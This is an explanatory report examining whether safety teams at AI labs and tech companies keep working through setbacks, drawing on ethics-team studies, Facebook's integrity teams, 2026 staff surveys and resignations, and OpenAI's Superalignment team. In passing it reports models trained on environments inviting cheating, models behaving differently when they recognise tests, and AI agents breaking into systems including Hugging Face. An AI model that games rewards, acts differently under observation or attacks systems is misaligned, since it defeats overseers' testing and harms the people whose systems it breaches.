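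AI companies also have fewer accidents to learn from. Hospitals see drug errors every day, and NASA could recover most of its boosters and inspect the rubber rings after a flight. Labs have near misses and can cause failures on purpose, as Anthropic did when it trained a model on environments that invited cheating, but they have not had a major disaster to compare these with. They also replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. A model may also behave differently when it can recognise a test, a problem engineers do not face when they test a rubber ring.

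These differences make it less certain that an aircraft carrier's habits would work in a lab, because a carrier's crew practises much the same operations thousands of times. They also make past success even weaker evidence of safety than it was at NASA. If a lab has released ten models without a disaster, the risk per release could still be as high as about 26%, by the formula used for the shuttle. That calculation assumes the eleventh model is no more dangerous than the first ten, although the lab is building it to be more capable.

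## Studies of safety and ethics teams in technology companies

Technology companies resemble frontier labs more closely than hospitals or aircraft carriers do. They recruit many of the same people, reward them for launching products, and reorganise often. Many also employ staff to look for harms in their own products, usually unfairness or invasion of privacy rather than a model escaping human control. These staff often complain to researchers that they have too little time, money and authority. It is less clear whether their work stops for that reason or because they lose faith in it.

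### Google's study of its own teams

In a project code-named Aristotle, Google tried to find out why some of its teams did better than others. Google's *Understand team effectiveness* (2015) describes how researchers compared 115 engineering teams and 65 sales teams, with a median of nine members. To measure how well the teams did, they asked executives, team leaders and members to rate them, and compared sales results with quarterly quotas. They decided against counting the bugs each team had fixed, because a team that fixes many bugs may have written many.

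The researchers then tested hundreds of variables with more than 35 statistical models. How people worked together mattered more than who was on the team. Five factors stood out, in this order:

1. Psychological safety
2. Dependability (members finish good work on time)
3. Structure and clarity (members know what the team expects of them)
4. Meaning (the work matters to them personally)
5. Impact (they think the work makes a difference)

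Team size, seniority, workload and members' individual performance had no significant connection with effectiveness.

Google's five factors do not include confidence in the team's ability. Impact comes closest to confidence in being heard, but Google's survey measures it with the statement "I understand how our team's work contributes to the organization's goals." A model tester could agree with that statement and still expect a launch to go ahead whatever the tests show.

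Google published the ranking without effect sizes or the underlying data, so outsiders can't tell whether psychological safety matters slightly or much more than dependability. Testing so many variables also produces false positives. If 300 variables had nothing to do with effectiveness, about 15 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Google reduced this risk by looking for factors that affected several measures of effectiveness and appeared in different kinds of team.

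A harder problem is that only sales teams have sales quotas. Engineering teams are more like safety teams, and their effectiveness ratings were based on opinion. People who like their team may rate both its openness and its results highly, a difficulty that also affected Edmondson's study of a furniture company. Executives cared most about results such as sales and product launches, so they might give a low rating to a safety team that did excellent work but delayed a launch.

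Google reported a 6% rise in psychological safety ratings among its teams that adopted a new habit, such as opening each meeting by describing a risk someone had taken that week. But teams willing to adopt such a habit may have been keen to improve anyway.

Research on other software teams leaves similar gaps. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. These mostly link psychological safety to higher productivity, better software, more innovation and more satisfied teams. But there is little evidence about how to increase psychological safety effectively, or whether the benefits last. A lab that ran a workshop on speaking up would have little research to help it predict whether the effect would last through the next launch. Researchers also define psychological safety differently, which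 makes their results hard to compare.

### Ethics staff who have to persuade

Some companies employ people to do "responsible AI" work, which means finding and reducing harms such as bias in AI products. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did this work at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen worked on it as individuals rather than in a team, and 11 did it voluntarily on top of their official job. The interviewees most often described companies that acted only under outside pressure, especially bad publicity. Some got managers' attention by asking what would happen if the investigative journalists at ProPublica found out.

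*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Ethics staff said that colleagues were usually friendly and wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff could not insist on changes. When a recommendation threatened a launch date, ethics staff often heard that there was no time.

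Psychological safety would not solve this problem, and a pleasant atmosphere may make it harder to object. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports that some engineers found it harder to raise a concern because their boss was friendly. One engineer found it easier when working remotely, because a distant manager's opinion mattered less.

Companies also demanded proof that ethics staff could rarely supply. An intern told Ali and colleagues that one team had to show the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence that strong. NASA's managers had similarly expected engineers to prove that a shuttle would fail.

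Reorganisations are especially damaging for people without formal authority, who rely on personal relationships to get things done. Such a person may spend half a year winning over a product manager who then moves to another department. One intern had three bosses in three months.

Ethics staff also risked damaging their careers. One interviewee, who had started a company's AI ethics work, left because they might have had to blow the whistle without any protection. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines, as evidence of this risk. In Bandura's theory, people gain confidence by seeing others like them succeed, and Gebru's case suggests that they can also lose it by watching someone else's dispute, even at another company.

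Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six replies are far too few to estimate how isolated ethics staff are. For the main interviews, the researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. These interviews are good evidence of how ethics work can fail, but not of how often it does.

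### What helps the work survive

Rakova and colleagues also asked what made responsible AI work easier. Interviewees mentioned review boards, clear routes for taking problems to senior management, and ways to hold teams to their promises. They wanted product teams' performance targets to include responsible AI, so that colleagues would not have to choose between helping them and earning a promotion. At a workshop, several groups of participants recommended a power to veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule the veto.

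Ethics staff also told Ali and colleagues that product teams accepted suggestions more readily while a product was still an idea. Many teams consulted them only after training the model, when a change could mean rushed work before launch. A few companies had begun to require an assessment at the start, with a committee to review sensitive products. Most of the staff who described these rules liked them.

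Widder and colleagues studied software engineers in general rather than ethics specialists. In 2022 they surveyed 115 people, most of whom had faced an ethical concern at work, and interviewed 21 of them. Savings and family support made it easier to object, while dependants and work visas made it harder. One company had a rule that nobody had to work on software for military use, so an engineer there could refuse without needing courage or a sympathetic boss.

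Participants volunteered for the study, and only one of the 21 interviewees worked at a very large technology company at the time. Senior researchers at frontier labs probably have more savings and job offers than most of these engineers, so they should find it easier to object. None of the three interview studies tested these remedies against a comparison group. The recommendations come from people who know the work well and would also benefit from having more power.

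### More formal jobs, similar shortages

Responsible-AI work has become more established since these interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, a single enthusiast often did the work, sometimes after noticing a bias by accident. Since 2023, researchers have found more dedicated jobs and more routine tests. Good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets.

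Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give the work low priority. Managers still assign engineers to new products first, and evaluations have to fit the product team's schedule. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also describes formal duties increasing while leaders continue to resist. Giving someone a formal role therefore does not guarantee that anyone will act on their findings.

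The number of studies that mention a problem is only a rough guide to how common the problem is, because researchers often ask people specifically about obstacles. Most of the studies include American participants, and only nine include anyone from Asia. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, so they know the field from the inside but are connected to one of the companies it concerns.

Besides shortages, Deng and colleagues found widespread gaps in expertise. In one study they reviewed, many practitioners ran every fairness test in a software toolkit without understanding what the tests measured, then selected results to argue that a model was fair. Giving such a team more authority could make matters worse unless it also learned to use its tools.

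The work can be exhausting even for people who stay. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes "moral fatigue" among practitioners whose standards conflict with their employer's incentives, and recommends explicit procedures so that the work does not depend on the resolve of isolated individuals. Regret is common among developers more generally. IT Brew (2026) reported on a 2024 survey of 421 developers in which more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, so regret evidently does not always make people leave.

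### Teams that Facebook broke up

Facebook's Civic Integrity team worked on the social network's role in elections, including false information and fake accounts. Its members had an oath, which their leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, treated as a set of guiding principles. Former employees and the company said the team had fixed some of the network's problems, according to Time (2021).

Facebook's integrity teams suggested limiting the spread of false election claims from prominent politicians' accounts. Leaders rejected the idea, according to a report cited by BuzzFeed News. Nobody appears to have surveyed the teams' beliefs, but people seldom prepare a proposal that they are certain will fail, so at least some of the staff probably still hoped leaders would listen.

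Much of the resistance came from colleagues who dealt with politicians and the press. An internal memo, *Political Influence on Content Policy at Facebook*, said that the communications and public policy teams often blocked changes that could hurt powerful political figures. BuzzFeed News found a similar pattern in internal documents and interviews with 14 current and former employees. *Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban* quotes a note by a researcher who quit in August 2020, warning that integrity teams faced "increasing barriers to building safeguards".

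In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook dissolved the team. It moved roughly 300 people into a larger organisation called Central Integrity, as The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reported. The company said this would spread their experience more widely. Many former members concluded that Facebook no longer wanted a powerful team that put people ahead of profits.

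Some of the work continued, but with fewer specialists. More than 300 people across Facebook worked on the 2020 election. Before the 2022 midterms, roughly 60 focused mainly on elections and others divided their time, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. Midterms may need fewer staff than a presidential election, so the drop does not prove neglect. In its defence, Facebook said in 2021 that it had invested $13 billion in safety and had more than 40,000 people working on it (Fortune, 2021). But a company can employ thousands of moderators and still reject the changes its researchers consider most important.

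Money played a clearer part when Meta, Facebook's parent company, cut its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team's job was to identify ethical problems with Meta's products. Taylor (2022) describes the decision as part of a cost-cutting drive after Meta's profits and share price fell. A team can lose its budget this way even when its members are confident.

BuzzFeed News reported that after dissolving Civic Integrity, Facebook said it still had teams working on elections. OpenAI's Kolter made a similar point about that company's disbanded teams. To check such a claim, an outsider would need to know whether anyone still had the time to find problems and the authority to get them fixed.

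### Whether belief or power comes first

Safety work may stop because staff lose faith in it. It may also stop because the company denies them authority and money, and they lose faith because they see this happening. A lab would have reason to work on morale in the first case and to change who can delay a launch in the second.

The two are hard to separate because people with more authority usually have more reason to expect a hearing. Suppose that 100 imaginary safety teams suffer a setback. Half have the authority to delay a launch, and half do not. Work continues in 80% of the teams with authority and 30% of those without it, whatever their members believe:

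| | Teams that expect to be heard | Teams that do not |
|---|---|---|
| With authority | 32 of 40 continue | 8 of 10 continue |
| Without authority | 3 of 10 continue | 12 of 40 continue |
| All teams | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

In this example, confidence made no difference to whether the work continued among teams with the same authority. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that confidence kept the work going. The interview studies did not compare teams with the same authority.

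Widder and colleagues interviewed an engineer who had reported an error in a simulation of construction cranes. There had been several serious crane accidents, so the company investigated at once and found the cause. On another project, the same engineer worried that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance, and suggested a "maybe" result for properties near the boundary. The client did not care, and a manager threatened to fire the engineer, who quit.

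The outcomes probably differed because the crane company wanted to fix the problem and the insurance client did not. The engineer knew how to solve both problems and apparently had little formal authority in either case. The need for a willing client helps explain why some of the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help coworkers make a better product. That approach works only when the safer product is also the one the company wants to sell.

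Other evidence suggests that staff usually lack power before they lose motivation. Deng and colleagues found many reports of staff losing motivation because they lacked time, colleagues and support. Engineers told Widder and colleagues that they had quietly reduced their effort because they felt powerless. The people at Facebook were still making proposals when leaders turned them down. But most of these accounts are people's own explanations, and it is more comfortable to blame an employer than to admit giving up too early.

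Belief still seems to affect what people do with the power they have. Rakova and colleagues found that volunteers with no official role had investigated possible bias in models about to launch, and in several cases their results led the company to create a full-time team. In Widder and colleagues' study, someone working on hospital software refused to take part in a rushed update and dared the manager to fire them. The manager reconsidered. Someone convinced that objections were useless would probably not have refused, and so would not have learned that this objection could work.

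Staff also put their effort where they expect it to matter. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff worked closely with interested product teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it may leave the most careless teams with the least scrutiny. Model testers in an AI lab might likewise spend their time with managers who welcome bad news, while a more dangerous project gets less testing.

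On balance, these studies suggest that power more often comes first, and that belief affects whether people use the opportunities they have. The two can then reinforce each other, as in the spiral that Lindsley and colleagues described. For example, a team that gets a launch delayed may investigate the next flaw more thoroughly. If a team loses several arguments, it may stop collecting the evidence it needs to persuade others.

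Better evidence would require following the same people over time, or changing how much authority they have and observing the result. Deng and colleagues cite one study that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and by the second interview they felt that their field took AI ethics more seriously. Only two of the 161 studies in the review used controlled experiments. A lab with enough testing teams could run such an experiment by giving a random half of them the right to delay a launch by five days. It could ask all the teams before the change and six months later whether they expected their findings to matter, and count how many suspected flaws each team finished investigating.

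## What current and former lab staff say they believe

Many lab employees described their beliefs in public during 2026. Most of them expect AI to become far more capable within a few years, and many doubt that anyone knows how to make it safe. Some of the doubters have left their labs, while others are still doing safety work.

### Confidence in building

In an internal survey in August 2026, 91% of the 1,334 Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for comparison, and 39% expected the same. In a further poll in September, the public's figure rose to 44%.

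The staff expected equally fast progress in their own field. Their median estimate was that by the end of 2030 AI will be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model, according to *Anthropic 内部调查* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. They differed from the public mainly about the speed of progress. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought existing AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do this on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

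It is possible to estimate roughly how many of Anthropic's employees responded. Andrew Trask counted 5,567 of them on LinkedIn in late July, a figure that Mowshowitz's blog thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). That implies a response rate of about 24%. If everyone who did not respond disagreed about the Nobel-level discovery, the share of all staff who expected one would be

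0.91 × 1,334 ÷ 5,567 = 22%

If everyone who didn't respond agreed, the overall figure would be 98%. The true figure is probably close to 91%, because people who expect AI to stall have little reason to join Anthropic. But a 24% response rate would be a serious problem for a question that colleagues disagree on, such as whether a safety finding would delay a launch.

The reported questions were about AI's abilities, productivity and jobs. They measure how confident staff are about building AI systems, but not whether staff think Anthropic can make those systems safe.

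### Confidence in solving

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his view that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, but he worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors.

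His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to oversee AI models, was similarly doubtful, writing that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

At NASA, by contrast, managers thought the shuttle was much safer than working engineers did. Marks was giving his impression, not survey results, and junior staff may be less willing to tell a team leader what they think. But if he is right, safety staff's bosses already believe the danger is real, and safety staff need to convince them to do something expensive about it.

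An estimate of the risk of extinction is a poor measure of confidence in solving, because it combines several beliefs. One way to break it down is

chance of extinction = chance of superintelligence × chance that alignment fails × chance that failure kills everyone

Suppose two researchers both think there is an 80% chance of superintelligence within ten years. The first thinks alignment has a 40% chance of failing, and that a failure would have a 35% chance of killing everyone. The second puts these chances at 15% and 95%. Both would tell a journalist that the risk of extinction is about 11%, though the first is much less confident that anyone will solve alignment.

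Such estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers. According to Nolan, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. A narrower disaster can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and it covered the whole field rather than people who work on alignment. There appears to be no recent survey of whether safety staff in the labs expect to solve the problem in time.

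David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026, thinks the company is overconfident about solving safety problems. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes, he wrote that OpenAI's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", and he blamed this on a culture of people who had succeeded through "extreme confidence".

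OpenAI releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". This is reasonable if problems show up quickly and do little damage before someone fixes them. Robinson thinks those conditions won't hold for future models. Before companies build much more capable systems, he wants them to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and he wants new science to ensure models behave safely when nobody is watching.

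His explanation fits the experiment by Audia and colleagues, in which students who had done well kept their old strategy after the market changed. But Robinson had just decided to leave the company he was describing, and he offered only his own interpretation of its culture.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. If OpenAI does these things reliably, its optimism is less "unimpeded" than Robinson suggests.

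Some of OpenAI's leaders have also expressed doubts. In September its vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast". Clark was unsure of the answer, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). His comment suggests that the culture is not purely optimistic, but leaders can worry and still keep a release process that assumes they can fix whatever goes wrong.

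### Confidence in being the better company

Marks gave two reasons why AI companies keep building more capable systems despite their safety staff's worries: commercial incentives, and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. He said he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make a catastrophe less likely.

Jacob Coxon heard the argument about rivals while at Anthropic and rejected it. The 27-year-old researcher worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and resigned on 8 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* gives most of his statement. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

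A letter published in July offers some support for this contrast. Its signatories, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies according to a count quoted by Willison (2026), wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Trask, quoted by thezvi, compared an early count of the signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

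Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. This could be because Anthropic's staff worry more, or because OpenAI employs more people in jobs such as sales, whom nobody asked to sign. The LinkedIn headcounts add up to about 26,000, while the Bloomberg column counted about 11,000 employees at four companies, so the true shares of staff who signed may be larger.

The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signing did not commit them to slowing down now. Many people in the industry think that no single lab can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee could therefore sign the letter and support the race in the meantime.

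Other testimony complicates Coxon's picture of OpenAI. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki had also signed the July letter. But Coxon wrote about "many" people at OpenAI, which could be true even if its chief scientist is worried. Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. He had joined Anthropic only in July, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

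The argument about rivals can be put in numbers. Suppose that the first company to build superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. If the careful company stays out of the race, the risk is 20%. If it joins, it has a probability p of finishing first, but the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety and adds x percentage points to the risk, whoever wins. The total risk is then

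p × (10 + x) + (1 − p) × (20 + x) = 20 + x − 10p

Joining reduces the risk only if x is less than 10p. If the careful company has a 40% chance of winning, joining reduces the risk as long as its presence adds less than 4 points. If its presence adds 6 points, the risk rises to 22%, even though the company is more careful than its rivals.

Someone who believes strongly in their own company may think only about the gap between 10% and 20% and forget x. Amodei, at least, acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, but staff at no more than one lab can be right that theirs is the most responsible. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio writes in *Bengio* (2026) that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally.

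Coxon described a more passive reason for carrying on. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, he said there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was get on with their own work and make it as safe as possible.

Safety staff can evidently persist without much confidence that the overall problem will be solved. This is consistent with Bandura's theory, which concerns people's confidence in a particular task. A researcher may be sure they can build a better detector and still doubt that detectors will be enough. People may also stay because they think a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth years of work, or because they like their colleagues and pay.

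Someone who thinks the race will happen anyway has a reason to finish their own safety work but little reason to argue for postponing the company's next training run. A lab full of such people could produce a lot of safety research, yet few of them would object to its schedule.

### Confidence in being heard

Several former staff seem to have doubted their company's willingness to act more than their own ability to do the work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He is optimistic that engineers can build the technical means to control the pace of AI development, but pessimistic about finding the political will to use them while outsiders can't see what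 the labs are doing.

Mrinank Sharma's beliefs are less clear. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and resigned in February 2026 with a letter to colleagues warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The remark could mean that Anthropic had ignored safety findings, but it could equally refer to ordinary compromises or his own choices. He gave no specific reason for leaving.

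Earlier departures from OpenAI fit the same pattern more clearly. When Jan Leike left in 2024, he complained that his safety team had been "sailing against the wind", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, said he resigned after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*.

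OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in October 2026, after the company dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they said that debates about safety and research happen there every day and are "often spirited and highly critical", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even if true, the statement is mostly about psychological safety and gives little idea of how often these debates change a launch.

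### Whether safety researchers should leave

In October 2026, Bengio urged the researchers at frontier labs who care most about safety to leave. He argued that safety work in the labs isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the labs' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also thinks governments are not on course to regulate AI in time.

In his appeal, Bengio admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" in order to carry on. It closely resembles the denial in Bénabou's model. His account is evidence that a brilliant researcher can fall into such denial, but it can't establish that current lab staff are making the same mistake, since many of them say openly that the danger is serious.

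The careers charity 80,000 Hours has encouraged some people who worry about AI to consider jobs at the labs, particularly in safety, while warning that other roles could do harm. Bengio accepts that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. Benton describes former colleagues who fear that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place.

This concern about replacements matters because a researcher's contribution is only the difference between what happens with them and what happens without them. Suppose a tester at a lab finds six serious flaws a year, and their replacement would find four. By staying, the tester adds two. If the tester could find three a year at an independent organisation that would otherwise leave the post empty, leaving would be better. If the lab could not fill the vacancy, staying would add six.

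People who count flaws assume that finding one makes the world safer, which Bengio questions. If the lab fixes each flaw and then launches sooner than it otherwise could, its testers may be helping it to race. His argument is much weaker if their findings sometimes stop a launch. Whether finding flaws makes the world safer therefore depends on whether the team has a say in what its company does, which may differ even between teams at the same lab.

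The type of job matters too. Coxon helped make Anthropic's models more capable, so even people who reject Bengio's advice to safety researchers could approve of his decision to leave. Marks does safety research, so his departure would have a different effect.

Outside organisations can also get some of the access that makes lab jobs attractive. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. But OpenAI chose to grant that access and could refuse it next time.

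Bengio writes that he has "never been more confident" that there is a path to AI that stays under human control. He has a stake in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wants people to join efforts like it. LawZero doesn't answer to shareholders, but its confidence that the problem can be solved deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work, which shows that they are interested but not that it will succeed.

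### How a resignation affects colleagues

Coxon's resignation prompted others to speak. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's announcement and 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had said much the same before. paddo thinks the difference this time was that colleagues who still worked at the labs agreed in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists eight people besides Coxon as sounding the alarm, six of whom worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

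Amodei told CNN that he, too, agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed. They differed on the remedy: Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to control the pace without halting technical progress. Paddo's conclusion in September that Amodei's agreement had changed nothing now looks too harsh, because on 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

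Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves reveal it once enough others have done so. Suppose ten researchers privately think their company should slow down. The first will say so unprompted, the second after one person has spoken, the third after two, and so on. Once the first speaks, the other nine eventually follow. But if the second researcher waits for two people instead of one, the first remains alone.

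Ten people can therefore make one statement or ten without any change in their opinions, depending on how willing one of them is to speak. So the earlier silence was weak evidence that staff were content, and the replies to Coxon are weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind. The summer's break-ins by AI agents may also have made people more willing to speak, regardless of what Coxon did.

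Benton is a small example of the effect. He had already left Anthropic when Coxon resigned, so Coxon's resignation can't have caused him to leave. He had meant to explain his decision at some point, but wrote that the resignation made him want to do so sooner.

Departures could also discourage those who remain, much as many ethics staff took Timnit Gebru's exit from Google as a warning. KJZZ reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. They were well placed to know those colleagues' views, but they were also in a dispute with the company.

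A lab that surveyed its staff might miss this loss of confidence. Suppose six members of a safety team rate the statement "if we report a serious flaw, the launch will move" at 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, an average of 3. The two most doubtful members resign, and the average of the remaining four is 3.75. If the resignations then lower each remaining member's rating by half a point, the average falls to 3.25, which is still higher than the original 3. Managers would see an improvement, although two people had left and the other four had become more doubtful. To detect the loss, the lab would need to compare each person's answers before and after the resignations, and to ask the people who left.

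### Who speaks and what they have to gain

Staff who speak in public are not a random sample. People with strong views have more reason to post them, and people with senior jobs get more attention. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated may see little point in saying so while colleagues discuss human extinction. Only about 4% of staff at the three companies in Trask's count signed the July letter, even though it drew an unusually large number of signatures.

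What employees are allowed to say also matters. In 2024 OpenAI's exit paperwork tied departing employees' vested shares to a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back under that provision, according to The Hindu's *OpenAI's Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions*. That same year, 11 current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to let staff voice concerns without fear of retaliation, and most withheld their names. The signatories of the July 2026 letter, including Amodei, gave their names. Signing is easier once the chief executive has signed, so the larger number of signatories may reflect permission as much as greater worry.

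Money can lead staff to understate or overstate the risks of AI in their testimony. Employees who own shares may lose a lot if their warnings lead to strict regulation. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interviewer told Bengio that Anthropic's stock market debut had made many of its employees millionaires, and some billionaires. But describing a product as powerful enough to end the world may also attract investors.

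Coxon gave up some of that money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. This makes it less likely that his warning was a marketing stunt, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is right.

After Robinson's resignation, one reader proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 quoted the suggestion in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). This would help readers judge a warning, but disclosure by those who stay would be just as useful. An employee who owns millions of dollars in shares and thinks the company should keep building has at least as strong a conflict of interest as one who has sold their shares and left.

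## What happened to safety work when labs met setbacks and commercial pressure

Records of labs' decisions show more reliably than interviews whether safety work continued, because employees who have lost faith in a lab may still finish their current experiment, and a lab may praise its safety team while refusing it computing power. For each decision, it helps to know what the setback or pressure was, what the team reportedly believed, what happened to its work, and what else could explain the outcome.

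The records are most complete for OpenAI and Anthropic. By August 2026, both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to keep launching products but also to avoid a public accident.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline and promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

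The Superalignment team's leaders believed they had a chance. That month, in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike called the goal ambitious and gave the deadline as mid-2027. He was cautiously optimistic because he thought the team had a starting point it could improve by trial and error. Many others doubted that anyone could solve the problem at all.

The team lasted ten months. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips used to train and run models, according to Quartz.

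The exact size of the shortfall is hard to determine because OpenAI worded the promise loosely. It promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years, for aligning superintelligence, a problem to which it expected many teams to contribute. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the promise amounted to 20 units over four years, or 5 a year on an even schedule. If the whole company used 100 units in the first year, devoting 5% of them to the problem would have kept the promise.

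daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an investigation by the New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1–2%. In this example, that would be between a fifth and two fifths of what OpenAI owed. This is a serious shortfall, though smaller than the contrast between 20% and 1% suggests. A new team might also need little computing power at first, but this one was asking for more than it got.

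Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying that he joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. OpenAI then closed the team and said it would integrate the members more deeply into its other research.

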